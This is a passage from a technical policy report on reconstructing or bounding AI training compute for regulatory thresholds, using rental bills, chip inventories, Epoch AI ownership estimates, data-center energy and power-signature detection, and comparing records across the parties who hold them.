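| $1.50 | Low end of Denain and Wu's range | 14.7 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |
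| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 | 8.0 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| $3.53 | Advertised prices, October 2026 | 6.2 million | 8.9 × 10^24 |

The chip type matters as much as the price. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, so an hour on one costs more but may buy more operations per dollar. An investigator who knows the bill but not the chip type has to calculate the compute for each type the provider offered at the time.

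### Contracts, credits and idle capacity

Large developers rarely pay the price on a public index. They sign contracts for months or years, and a longer commitment usually gets a lower price. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-center companies earn per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, had contracts of three to six months at about $40 million per megawatt per year. Five-year contracts at other companies earned $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The contracts covered different hardware and services, so length doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, an investigator who applied a short-term price to a five-year contract could underestimate the chip time by a factor of two to four.

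The contract date also matters because rental prices can change substantially within a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the rise in prices per GPU-hour at about 30% between the start of the year and May. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A developer that signed in January may have paid the January price all year, so the right price is the contract price, not the market price on the day training began.

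Invoices for reserved capacity can introduce a different error. A customer that reserves 10,000 chips for a year pays for all of them, even if it leaves some idle or sublets them. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers who arrange chip rentals think some developers committed to more than they needed. If a developer sublets a third of its chips, its bill includes operations performed by another company, which may have no contract with the original provider. An investigator who collects invoices only from cloud providers would attribute those operations to the wrong developer and could miss the other company altogether.

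Idle, sublet and wasted hours all make the converted figure too high, so it remains a valid upper limit. Discounts and credits are a more serious problem because they make it too low. Suppose a cloud company invests in a developer partly in credits for chip time. If the developer uses $30 million of chip time and covers $20 million of it with credits, it pays $10 million in cash. Converting that payment at the normal price would give a third of the real chip time, and the supposed upper limit could be well below the compute the developer used.

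An investigator who wants a safe upper limit should therefore add credits back to the bill, then use the lowest price the developer could plausibly have paid and the highest utilization it could have achieved. For a best estimate, the actual contract price and a typical utilization are better. For the invented $22 million bill, $1.50 an hour and 60% utilization would give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the figure in the table's middle row. That is too high to clear the developer, so the investigator would have to ask for the actual number of hours.

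A developer that owns its chips has no rental bill for the run, and counting the chips is simpler than estimating hours from their purchase cost. The developer may have bought them years earlier, and its accounts spread the cost over their expected life. Dividing one year's share of that cost by a market rental price would give a number of chip-hours, but the estimate would depend on the company's accounting choices and leave out electricity, buildings and staff.

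Spending on other kinds of services doesn't convert well to compute either. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company's model usually pays by the token, and the price of tokens is a poor measure of the compute used to produce them. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported that token prices fell sharply during the year while GPU rental prices rose, and attributed the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The same budget could therefore buy many more tokens in November than in January, even if each token took as much compute to produce. For these purchases, an investigator needs the number of tokens and an estimate of the model's active parameters.

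The total cost of a project is an even weaker guide to its compute. Casper and colleagues point out that data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot of it. A developer could therefore choose its data source to make a project look small by either measure. They recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, so that each can catch cases the other misses.

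### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report for DeepSeek-V3 gives the best-known cost figure for a training run, about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per H800-hour. Dividing the cost by the hourly price gives the accelerator-hours used, about 2.8 million. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of them, and the rest went to extending the model's context and to post-training.

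At the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s and DeepSeek's measured utilization of 38.9%, those hours amount to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about 5% more than the total for pretraining alone, which is expected because the hours include the later stages.

The match is good because DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying the hours by an assumed price of $2, so dividing by $2 gives back the same hours. Nobody was billed that amount. An analyst who had read the cost in a news report that left out the assumed price would have had to guess the price. At $1.50 an hour the total would be 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and at $3.00 it would be 2.6 × 10^24. Both are below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so either guess would have led to the same legal result.

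The cost figure also leaves out work that real invoices would include. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. Casper and colleagues object that the figure also omits the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from which DeepSeek distilled some of DeepSeek-V3's abilities. They call the figure misleadingly low and say DeepSeek did not report R1's development cost.

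Most of the omitted work wouldn't count under the European Commission's rule either, though running R1 to produce the training examples presumably would. If an investigator had DeepSeek's complete invoices instead of its cost figure, the total would include too much, because the bills would cover the experiments, R1 and everything else the company did on those chips.

### Installed, operating and allocated chips

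An inventory avoids the question of price, but a company's chips can be counted in several ways. Installed chips are mounted and connected in a data center. Operating chips are also powered, tested and available for work. Allocated chips are the operating chips that a particular developer, team or project may use. Only the chips allocated to a developer count toward the upper limit on its compute, regardless of who owns them.

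Purchases come before all of these, and the delay can substantially change an estimate of how much computing power is running. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it had cut this to weeks. The total delay can be longer because a chip maker may record a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer.

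An announcement of a purchase is therefore weak evidence of how much a company could compute on a given date. Erben and colleagues give the example of Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. They suggest that regulators use such announcements and required disclosures to map large clusters and their owners. As a last resort, regulators could investigate suspicious cases with satellite images and similar monitoring. They could also require chip sellers to report large transactions. The revoked US executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak.

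### Calculating the ceiling

Once the investigator knows the number of allocated chips, the upper limit is:

Ceiling = allocated chips × seconds available × peak speed × highest plausible utilization

Suppose a developer had 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilization, they could have performed 100,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 31 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and three times California's.

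A figure based on 40% utilization is a ceiling only if the developer couldn't have achieved a higher rate. Some published runs have exceeded 50%, and at 60% the total would be 4.6 × 10^26. If the chips ran at full speed without interruption, the total would be 7.7 × 10^26, which no run would reach. The limit doubles if the chips could have computed with 8-bit numbers, so a careful investigator would use the 8-bit peak unless the developer's software could not have used it.

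These cautious assumptions still give a useful upper limit for small developers. A company with 1,000 H100s could perform at most about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, even at 60% of the 8-bit peak. If it had no other chips and no earlier model to build on, it couldn't have crossed 10^25 in that time, so nobody needs to examine its token counts. The period has to include the whole run and any earlier stage that counts, because another 90 days on the same chips would put the limit above the threshold. If the developer added chips during that period, the investigator has to calculate the limit for each stretch separately, as with logged hours.

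### Epoch AI's estimates of owners and users

Outside analysts can't usually see a company's inventory, so they estimate it. Epoch AI publishes separate data on who owns AI chips and who uses them. It expresses both in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice an H100's peak speed counts as two. Analysts can then add up Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but actual performance may differ from what the peak speeds suggest.

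The ownership estimates start from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Allowing three months for installation reduces that to about 4 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million, without that adjustment.

Neither figure is the amount available to the company's AI laboratory. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and some use of Google's own models. Other chips run systems that recommend content or choose advertisements. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's total. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems. Meta shifted its priorities toward frontier AI later that year.

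Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are in the reverse situation, since they own very little hardware and rent nearly everything. An upper bound on their compute based on ownership data would be close to zero. Owners can also rent out their chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, but an inventory of xAI's property would still list those chips.

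Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute, rented or owned, each of five developers used for research, training and serving customers. The estimates draw on financial filings, the developers' statements about power capacity, other analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own studies of large data centers. The table shows the results for December 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column is the top of each range divided by the bottom.

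| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The ranges are narrowest for developers whose compute is in a few known places, such as SpaceXAI, which had most of its compute in two data centers in Memphis. Google DeepMind and Meta have the widest ranges because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide up the chips.

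OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of the data centers it rents, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips and using their specifications. It estimates about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

Spending provides a rough check. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate between those two dates, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year. The spending then works out to about $2.03 per H100-equivalent-hour, a plausible price for a large customer. Ignoring this growth and using the December figure for the whole year would nearly double the estimated chip time.

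The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 70% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year. Some of the gap could also exist because the two companies paid different prices.

The estimates also leave out the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks including it would raise each developer's total by about 25%. The omission makes little difference to a limit on training compute, because the developers don't control those chips.

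For companies of this size, the ceiling is too high to tell us much about a single model. Even the low estimate for SpaceXAI, 551,000 H100-equivalents, gives 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, which is 170 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Whether one of its models crossed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP depends on how the company divided its chips among jobs.

### The share that goes to final training runs

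Published data on that division is scarce. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with their spending on the final training runs of the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
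| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. None of these amounts includes serving customers, which Epoch AI estimates took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. They converted each released model's training compute, taken mostly from Epoch AI's database, to dollars by reversing the formula that converts a bill to compute. To allow for the time between training and release, they matched each period of spending with models released about three months later.

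This conversion has the same weaknesses as the one from dollars to FLOP. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run costs 4.7 times as much at the lowest utilization and highest price as at the highest utilization and lowest price. They ran 50,000 simulations, drawing values from distributions based on these ranges, and the shares in the table are their central estimates. For reinforcement learning, the article gives a utilization of 5–20% in its main text but 1–10% in its appendix. The lower range would make that stage more expensive and raise the share for final runs.

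A single model can also change the result. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed the models' final runs but could not remove the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since the spending in its prospectus covers rented compute but not research on hardware it owned.

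Denain and Wu warn that a share of spending isn't the same as a share of operations. Experiments often leave chips idle, while engineers tune a final run to keep them busy. If final runs take 10% of the chip time at 40% utilization and everything else runs at 20%, the final runs account for 18% of all operations. The share of spending is still more convenient for turning a ceiling into an estimate. If every hour cost about the same, it equals the final runs' share of accelerator-hours, and the investigator needs only the final runs' utilization to convert those hours into operations.

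If the developer with 100,000 H100s used them only for research and development, shares of 9.6–22.6% would give between 3.0 × 10^25 and 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it used half of them to serve customers, the range would be 1.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25. Both ranges are above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and below California's, whereas the ceiling was above both thresholds.

The calculation is only a rough guide to any one model. The shares come from three companies, describe periods that ended by September 2025, and average over a year of releases. A developer could use all 100,000 chips on a single run for 60 of the 90 days and reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold. If it released several models in the period, an analyst would have to divide the estimate among them.

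Denain and Wu define a final run as the pretraining and post-training of a released model, and classify synthetic data with other research. The European Commission's rule counts private synthetic data, so the share of compute that counts toward the 10^25 threshold may be larger than their final-run share. An investigator would need the developer's list of jobs to find out how much larger.

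## Data-center power and energy

Chips use electricity whenever they run, and utilities record each data center's consumption for billing. An investigator may therefore be able to get energy figures even when a developer has lost its logs or won't share them. Estimating computation from those figures requires assumptions about the building, the servers and the chips.

### From a meter reading to FLOP

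Only part of the electricity that enters a data center reaches the accelerators. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply take a share, which operators express as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Inside each server, ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans take another share. An investigator removes both and divides by the power of one chip:

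Accelerator-hours = facility energy ÷ (PUE × server overhead × power per chip)

Peak speed and utilization then convert the hours into FLOP, as in any accelerator-hour estimate.

Epoch AI uses the same factors in the opposite direction, to estimate a training run's power draw from its number of chips. For 2025, it assumes a PUE of 1.08, based on Google's disclosures about its data centers. It takes its server overhead of 1.82 from the DGX H100, an Nvidia server with eight H100s. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW) and each chip at 700 watts, and 10.2 kW divided by 8 × 700 watts is 1.82. At full rated power, one H100 therefore accounts for 1.08 × 1.82 × 700, or about 1,376 watts, at the facility's meter.

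Suppose a developer trained a model on H100s in a building that used 30 gigawatt-hours (GWh) during the run and hosted no other work. Dividing 30 GWh by 1,376 watts per H100 gives about 21.8 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization of the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, that is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | H100-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
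| Epoch AI's factors, full rated power | 21.8 million | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Servers average 80% of rated power | 27.3 million | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| PUE of 1.44 | 16.4 million | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Other computing equipment adds 14% to the servers' power | 19.1 million | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Other work used a third of the energy | 14.5 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The figures of 1.44 and 14% come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centers. It cites an industry average PUE of 1.44 for sites of 30 megawatts (MW) or more, compared with 1.09 for Google in 2025. An investigator who used Google's figure for an average site would overstate the compute by about a third. PUE also tends to rise in hot weather, so a yearly average may not fit a summer run.

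An upper limit on compute needs the lowest plausible PUE and power per chip, and the highest plausible utilization. Using rated power can make the limit too low, because lower power per chip means more chip-hours for the same energy. With a PUE of 1, 990 watts per H100 (a measured figure for a busy server) and 60% utilization, 30 GWh could have powered 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. On the same assumptions, reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic would take about 2.3 GWh, so a developer that used H100s and less electricity than that could not have crossed it.

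### What the meter covers

The factors an investigator has to remove depend on where the meter is.

| Meter | What the reading includes | What to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter for the site | Everything in the facility | PUE, other computing equipment, server overhead |
| Power unit in a rack | The servers, including their built-in fans | Server overhead |
| Sensor on an accelerator | That accelerator alone | Nothing |

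Readings from racks or chips are better for this purpose, but *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) notes that such detailed measurements usually can't be retrieved months or years after training. An investigator may have only the site's electricity bills, which also cover every other job in the building. Separating out the training run's energy use requires a list of those jobs, or at least the number of servers assigned to each.

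Idle time distorts energy less than it distorts logged hours. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured an eight-H100 server that drew 1.86 kW when idle and 7.92 kW when training a language model. At those power levels, servers that were idle for a tenth of the logged time would add 11% to the productive hours but less than 3% to the energy. The benefit is smaller when chips wait for each other mid-job, because they may then draw much more power than when the server is idle.

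### Rated power and measured power

Latif and colleagues tested the server at Brookhaven National Laboratory and measured its power at the rack. The 7.92 kW is the median over eight hours of training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about images. This is 78% of the server's rated power, although the accelerators were busy 93% of the time. Even a stress test that loaded the accelerators and CPUs together drew at most 8.48 kW.

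Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with power data that a cloud company submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for training on one or more servers. Demanding workloads drew at most 76% of rated power on average. Predicting training energy from rated power gave errors of 27–37%, while a model based on the number of operations per server reduced the average error to about 11%. The 80% assumed in the invented case is therefore closer to real training than Epoch AI's assumption of full rated power. Using the Brookhaven server's 7.92 kW directly would give 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

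Correcting the power without reconsidering utilization can introduce another error. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, each time for 200 passes through the same images, and changed only the batch size (the number of images processed in each step).

| Batch size | Median power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 images | 4.68 kW | 26 hours 45 minutes | 123 kWh |
| 4,096 images | 6.26 kW | 5 hours 15 minutes | 30 kWh |

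Both runs required about the same number of operations, but the one with small batches took five times as long and used four times as much energy. It drew only a quarter less power. An investigator who saw the lower power and raised the estimate of chip-hours but still assumed 40% utilization would greatly overstate the computation. Large language-model runs are tuned much more carefully than this small test, so differences between them should be smaller.

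### Energy per operation

The energy used per operation depends on the chip, the number format and the job, so an investigator can't skip the whole chain and divide a run's energy by a fixed amount. In the invented case, the facility used about 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, but that figure can't be applied to another run.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy per operation varies on a single A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They repeated one matrix multiplication in five number formats, with different values in the matrices and with the data stored in different parts of the chip. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit integers to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers. Within the 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, mostly because of the values multiplied, since a circuit uses more energy when more of its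 transistors switch. A developer's records can establish the number format, but nobody logs the values. The paper concludes that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an uncooperative operator could hide.

Moving data adds to the variation. In the measurements that *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao et al., 2026) uses, reading one byte from an A100's main memory takes as much energy as about 150 operations in the chip's matrix units. An operation in its general-purpose units takes about 18 times as much energy as the same operation in the matrix units. Some of the training and text-generation jobs measured for the paper ran for nearly the same time but differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per chip.

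Converting energy use into an operation count is especially hard for text generation, which matters for reinforcement learning. When an A100 generates text for only a few users at once, its matrix units fill the unused space in each block with zeros. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Karfakis and colleagues found that the chip executed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. The extra operations use electricity but aren't included in a count of the operations the model needs.

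Their results are much better in the other direction, when predicting energy from a known job. Given a job's model, settings and hardware, TokenJoule calculates the arithmetic and data movement, multiplies each by a published figure for the energy it uses per unit, and adds the energy the chips use when idle. On 27 training jobs using two to eight A100s, its predictions differed from the chips' measured energy by an average of 3%. An investigator who has only the energy can't recover the job from it, because many different jobs use the same amount.

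### Estimating FLOP from the power of two V100s

Energy per operation varies less when the chip and number format are fixed and the jobs are similar. An estimator can then use jobs with known operation counts to learn the conversion from energy to operations. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a first test on a small hobbyist computer, with an average error of 4.5% over 21 artificial training workloads. It warns that each new type of hardware would need its own calibration.

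In September 2026, the same researcher repeated the experiment on two V100s, older Nvidia data-center chips, connected by a fast link. A script built small transformers and trained them on random tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, varying their width, number of layers, sequence length and batch size. Of 91 configurations, 88 kept the chips busy more than 80% of the time on average, the researcher's threshold for resembling a serious training run. The researcher recorded ten runs of each configuration and got the true number of operations from a counter in PyTorch, a common library for training models.

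The estimator used three signals from the chips: their power, the share of time their memory was active, and the traffic on the link between them. It took the energy used above the idle level, subtracted amounts for memory traffic, link traffic and fixed overhead, and divided the remainder by the energy per trillion operations. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher fitted the estimator's constants on two-thirds of the workloads and tested it on the remaining third.

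| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

The extra signals made the simple formula slightly less accurate, possibly because each split had only about 59 workloads for calibration and the additional constants fitted the quirks of those workloads. The neural network, which had two layers of 32 units, used the signals better because it could learn nonlinear relationships, but it still missed the researcher's target of 10%. The median also doesn't show the largest errors. With the three-signal formula, many workloads were off by more than 20%. The estimator's error was larger on workloads designed to mislead it.

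This is good evidence that power measurements can help estimate training compute, but making such estimates for a real cluster is much harder. The researcher read power from sensors on the two chips, so the estimates didn't have to account for PUE, server overhead or other tenants. All the workloads used the same number format and the same general type of model, and none involved mixture-of-experts models or long reinforcement-learning attempts. In a cluster of 16,000 chips, much of the energy goes to communication across the network and to chips waiting for each other, which a test on two chips in one machine can't reproduce.

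Calibration is another obstacle. The estimator learned from dozens of workloads whose totals the researcher knew, and an investigator would need similar examples from the developer's hardware. The developer may have upgraded or dismantled the cluster since the run. If it still exists, the developer could rerun short sections of the original training with the same software and measure their energy use. This would require the developer's cooperation and a check that the settings matched the original.

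### Training, inference and other work

An investigator with a power record from a shared site also needs to know which parts of it were training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier for this that uses the chips' own sensors. Their data came from 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads (which run a finished model) and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. Of the training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put the classifier's average accuracy at 98.2%, but note that the sensor readings pass through software the operator controls.

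Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, which an auditor could do without relying on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads, sampling the current ten million times a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it hadn't seen. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief drop in power at the end of each step, which occurs because the parameter update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

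All the recordings came from one chip running models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. Equipping a large cluster this way would take thousands of probes, and regulators would have had to install them before training began. The recordings also show only the type of work, and two jobs recognizable as training could differ greatly in their number of operations.

A single meter for the whole facility would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how such a meter could detect training. The chips in a large run compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. This rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so the paper uses a tracking method from sonar that can follow a changing frequency. Using five minutes of simulated data, the method detected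 at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two meter readings per second, far more than utility bills or most ordinary metering provide.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators trying to hide their training runs. Even the most effective attempt left at least 87% of runs detectable over a day. These rates all come from a model of data-center power, not from measurements at a real site. The main run also took 90% of the simulated AI workload's peak power, so the results don't show how well the method would work where training is a small part of the load. Other workloads with a similar rhythm can also trigger a detection.

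The simulated rhythm may also be too fast for some of the largest runs. The simulation assumes 0.5 to 1.5 training steps per second, but Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply about six seconds per step, at 16 million tokens per batch and 400 TFLOP/s on each of 16,384 chips. A verifier would also have to search for slower rhythms, which could be harder to distinguish from normal changes in customer demand.

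These methods are useful for reconstruction because they can help identify the hours a cluster spent training. If a meter showed that a cluster had trained for 50 of 90 days, an investigator could leave out the energy from the other 40. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reported that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Heavy scientific computing, such as climate simulation, can draw similar amounts of power. The October simulations give a first estimate of how often AI inference is mistaken for training, but there is still no measured error rate for a full data center.

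### Satellite images, permits and grid data

Outsiders without access to a site's meters can estimate how much power it was built to use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database of such estimates, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30–79%.

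Cooling equipment is often the best visible evidence, because nearly all the electricity used by computers becomes heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat each can remove. Epoch AI then makes two calculations:

Computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × other equipment)

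The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than computers, such as power supplies. To get the facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies the power drawn by the computers by a peak PUE, usually 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. It expects a site's peak PUE to be slightly higher than its average because hot days require more cooling. The peak is appropriate for estimating a site's capacity, and the average for estimating its annual electricity consumption.

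At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. Other estimates are less precise. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error, as it did at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the initial estimate was an unrealistic 1.5 GW.

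Air-quality permits help to check the images. In the United States, data centers normally need these permits for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list how many generators there are and how much power each can supply. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at some of the largest sites it is much lower. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

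For a site with 100 MW of electrical power for computing, filled with H100s, the second formula gives about 69,000 chips. Over 90 days at 40% utilization, they could perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An error of a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 1.5 × 10^26 to 3.0 × 10^26. Even the low end is above California's threshold, so the site could have trained a model that exceeds it, but this estimate can't establish whether such a training run took place.

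The chips are usually uncertain too. When Epoch AI doesn't know what a building contains, it infers the chip type from its estimates of which chips the company owned at the time. It also may not know who rents the site or how much of it they rent. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, so the image method doesn't work on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Both limitations make it harder for a regulator to repeat an estimate.

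For a particular run, a data center's construction and start dates may be more useful than its capacity. A series of images can show when workers finished the roof and installed the cooling, and thermal drone images can help show when the building began operating. If a developer claims to have trained a model there in the spring but the cooling units arrived in July, the training must have happened somewhere else.

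According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW continuously. At 40% utilization, those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in about 29 days. The local utility can see such a load, but its size alone doesn't distinguish the facility from other industrial users.

### Energy figures under the AI Act

The technical documentation that providers keep under the AI Act is another source, because Annex XI requires it to include the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this information to infer how many hours the hardware ran, if the data is detailed enough. The regulator would also need to know whether the energy figure came from a meter, because many published figures are calculated from accelerator-hours, and converting those back only reproduces the developer's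 own assumptions.

According to Newkirk and colleagues, Meta bases its carbon estimates for Llama on chip-hours multiplied by rated power. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 30.84 million H100-hours on the model card, at 700 watts each, would give 21.6 GWh. Dividing that energy by 700 watts returns the same number of hours, so it can't be used to check whether the reported hours are correct.

The conversion can also produce a wrong answer, as it does for the open Swiss model Apertus. *Apertus* (2025) gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 5 GWh for training the 70-billion-parameter version. The energy figure assumes 4,096 chips running at 560 watts each for 90 days, the developers' estimate of how long training would take once everything worked properly. That comes to 8.8 million chip-hours, but the main run used only about 6 million, not counting startup and downtime. An investigator who divided 5 GWh by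 560 watts would therefore overstate the logged hours by almost half. Adjusting for PUE and server overhead would also be a mistake, because the 560 watts covers only the module that contains the chip.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) again assumes 560 watts per chip, which gives about 1.1 GWh over roughly 2 million chip-hours. The estimate covers only logged production segments of continued pretraining and excludes later training, evaluations and idle time. Some of the excluded work would count toward the EU's cumulative total. To convert such a figure into compute, a regulator would need the underlying meter readings, the meter's location, and the dates and jobs the readings cover.

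## Checking the records against one another

An investigator with two kinds of evidence for the same run can compare them. Two estimates agree if, after being adjusted to cover the same work, each is within the other's likely error. An estimate agrees with an upper limit if it is lower, but this is a much weaker result. For example, a chip inventory that could have supported 3 × 10^26 FLOP is compatible with an operation count of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but also with almost any other figure a developer might report.

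Records can agree and still be wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the records come from different parties. A token count and a scheduler log both come from the developer, who could alter both, and one honest mistake about which jobs belonged to the run could affect both. An invoice or a utility bill comes from another company, which keeps its records in order to get paid.

### Who holds each record

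| Record | Usual holder | What it establishes or limits | Errors it shares with other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Developer | Operations the training required | Omitted stages may also be missing from the scheduler log |
| Scheduler log | Developer | Accelerator-hours | Omitted stages may also be missing from the token count |
| Reported MFU | Developer | Operations per hour | Uses the same parameter count and often the same token count as the operation count |
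| Reported energy use | Developer | Accelerator-hours, if it comes from a meter | If calculated from chip-hours, any error in the scheduler log |
| Cloud invoice | Cloud provider | Upper limit on hours rented | None with the token count, but needs a utilization figure |
| Chip inventory | Chip seller or data-center owner | Upper limit on hours available | Needs the same utilization figure as the invoice |
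| Site electricity bill | Utility | Upper limit on hours the power could support | Needs the utilization figure and the developer's list of other jobs |
| Benchmark scores | Independent testers | Rough indication of total compute | Few, but assumes that the developer was about as efficient as others |

Most of the outside records establish hours. To convert hours to operations, an investigator needs the utilization, which usually comes from the developer, and a dishonest developer could misreport it.

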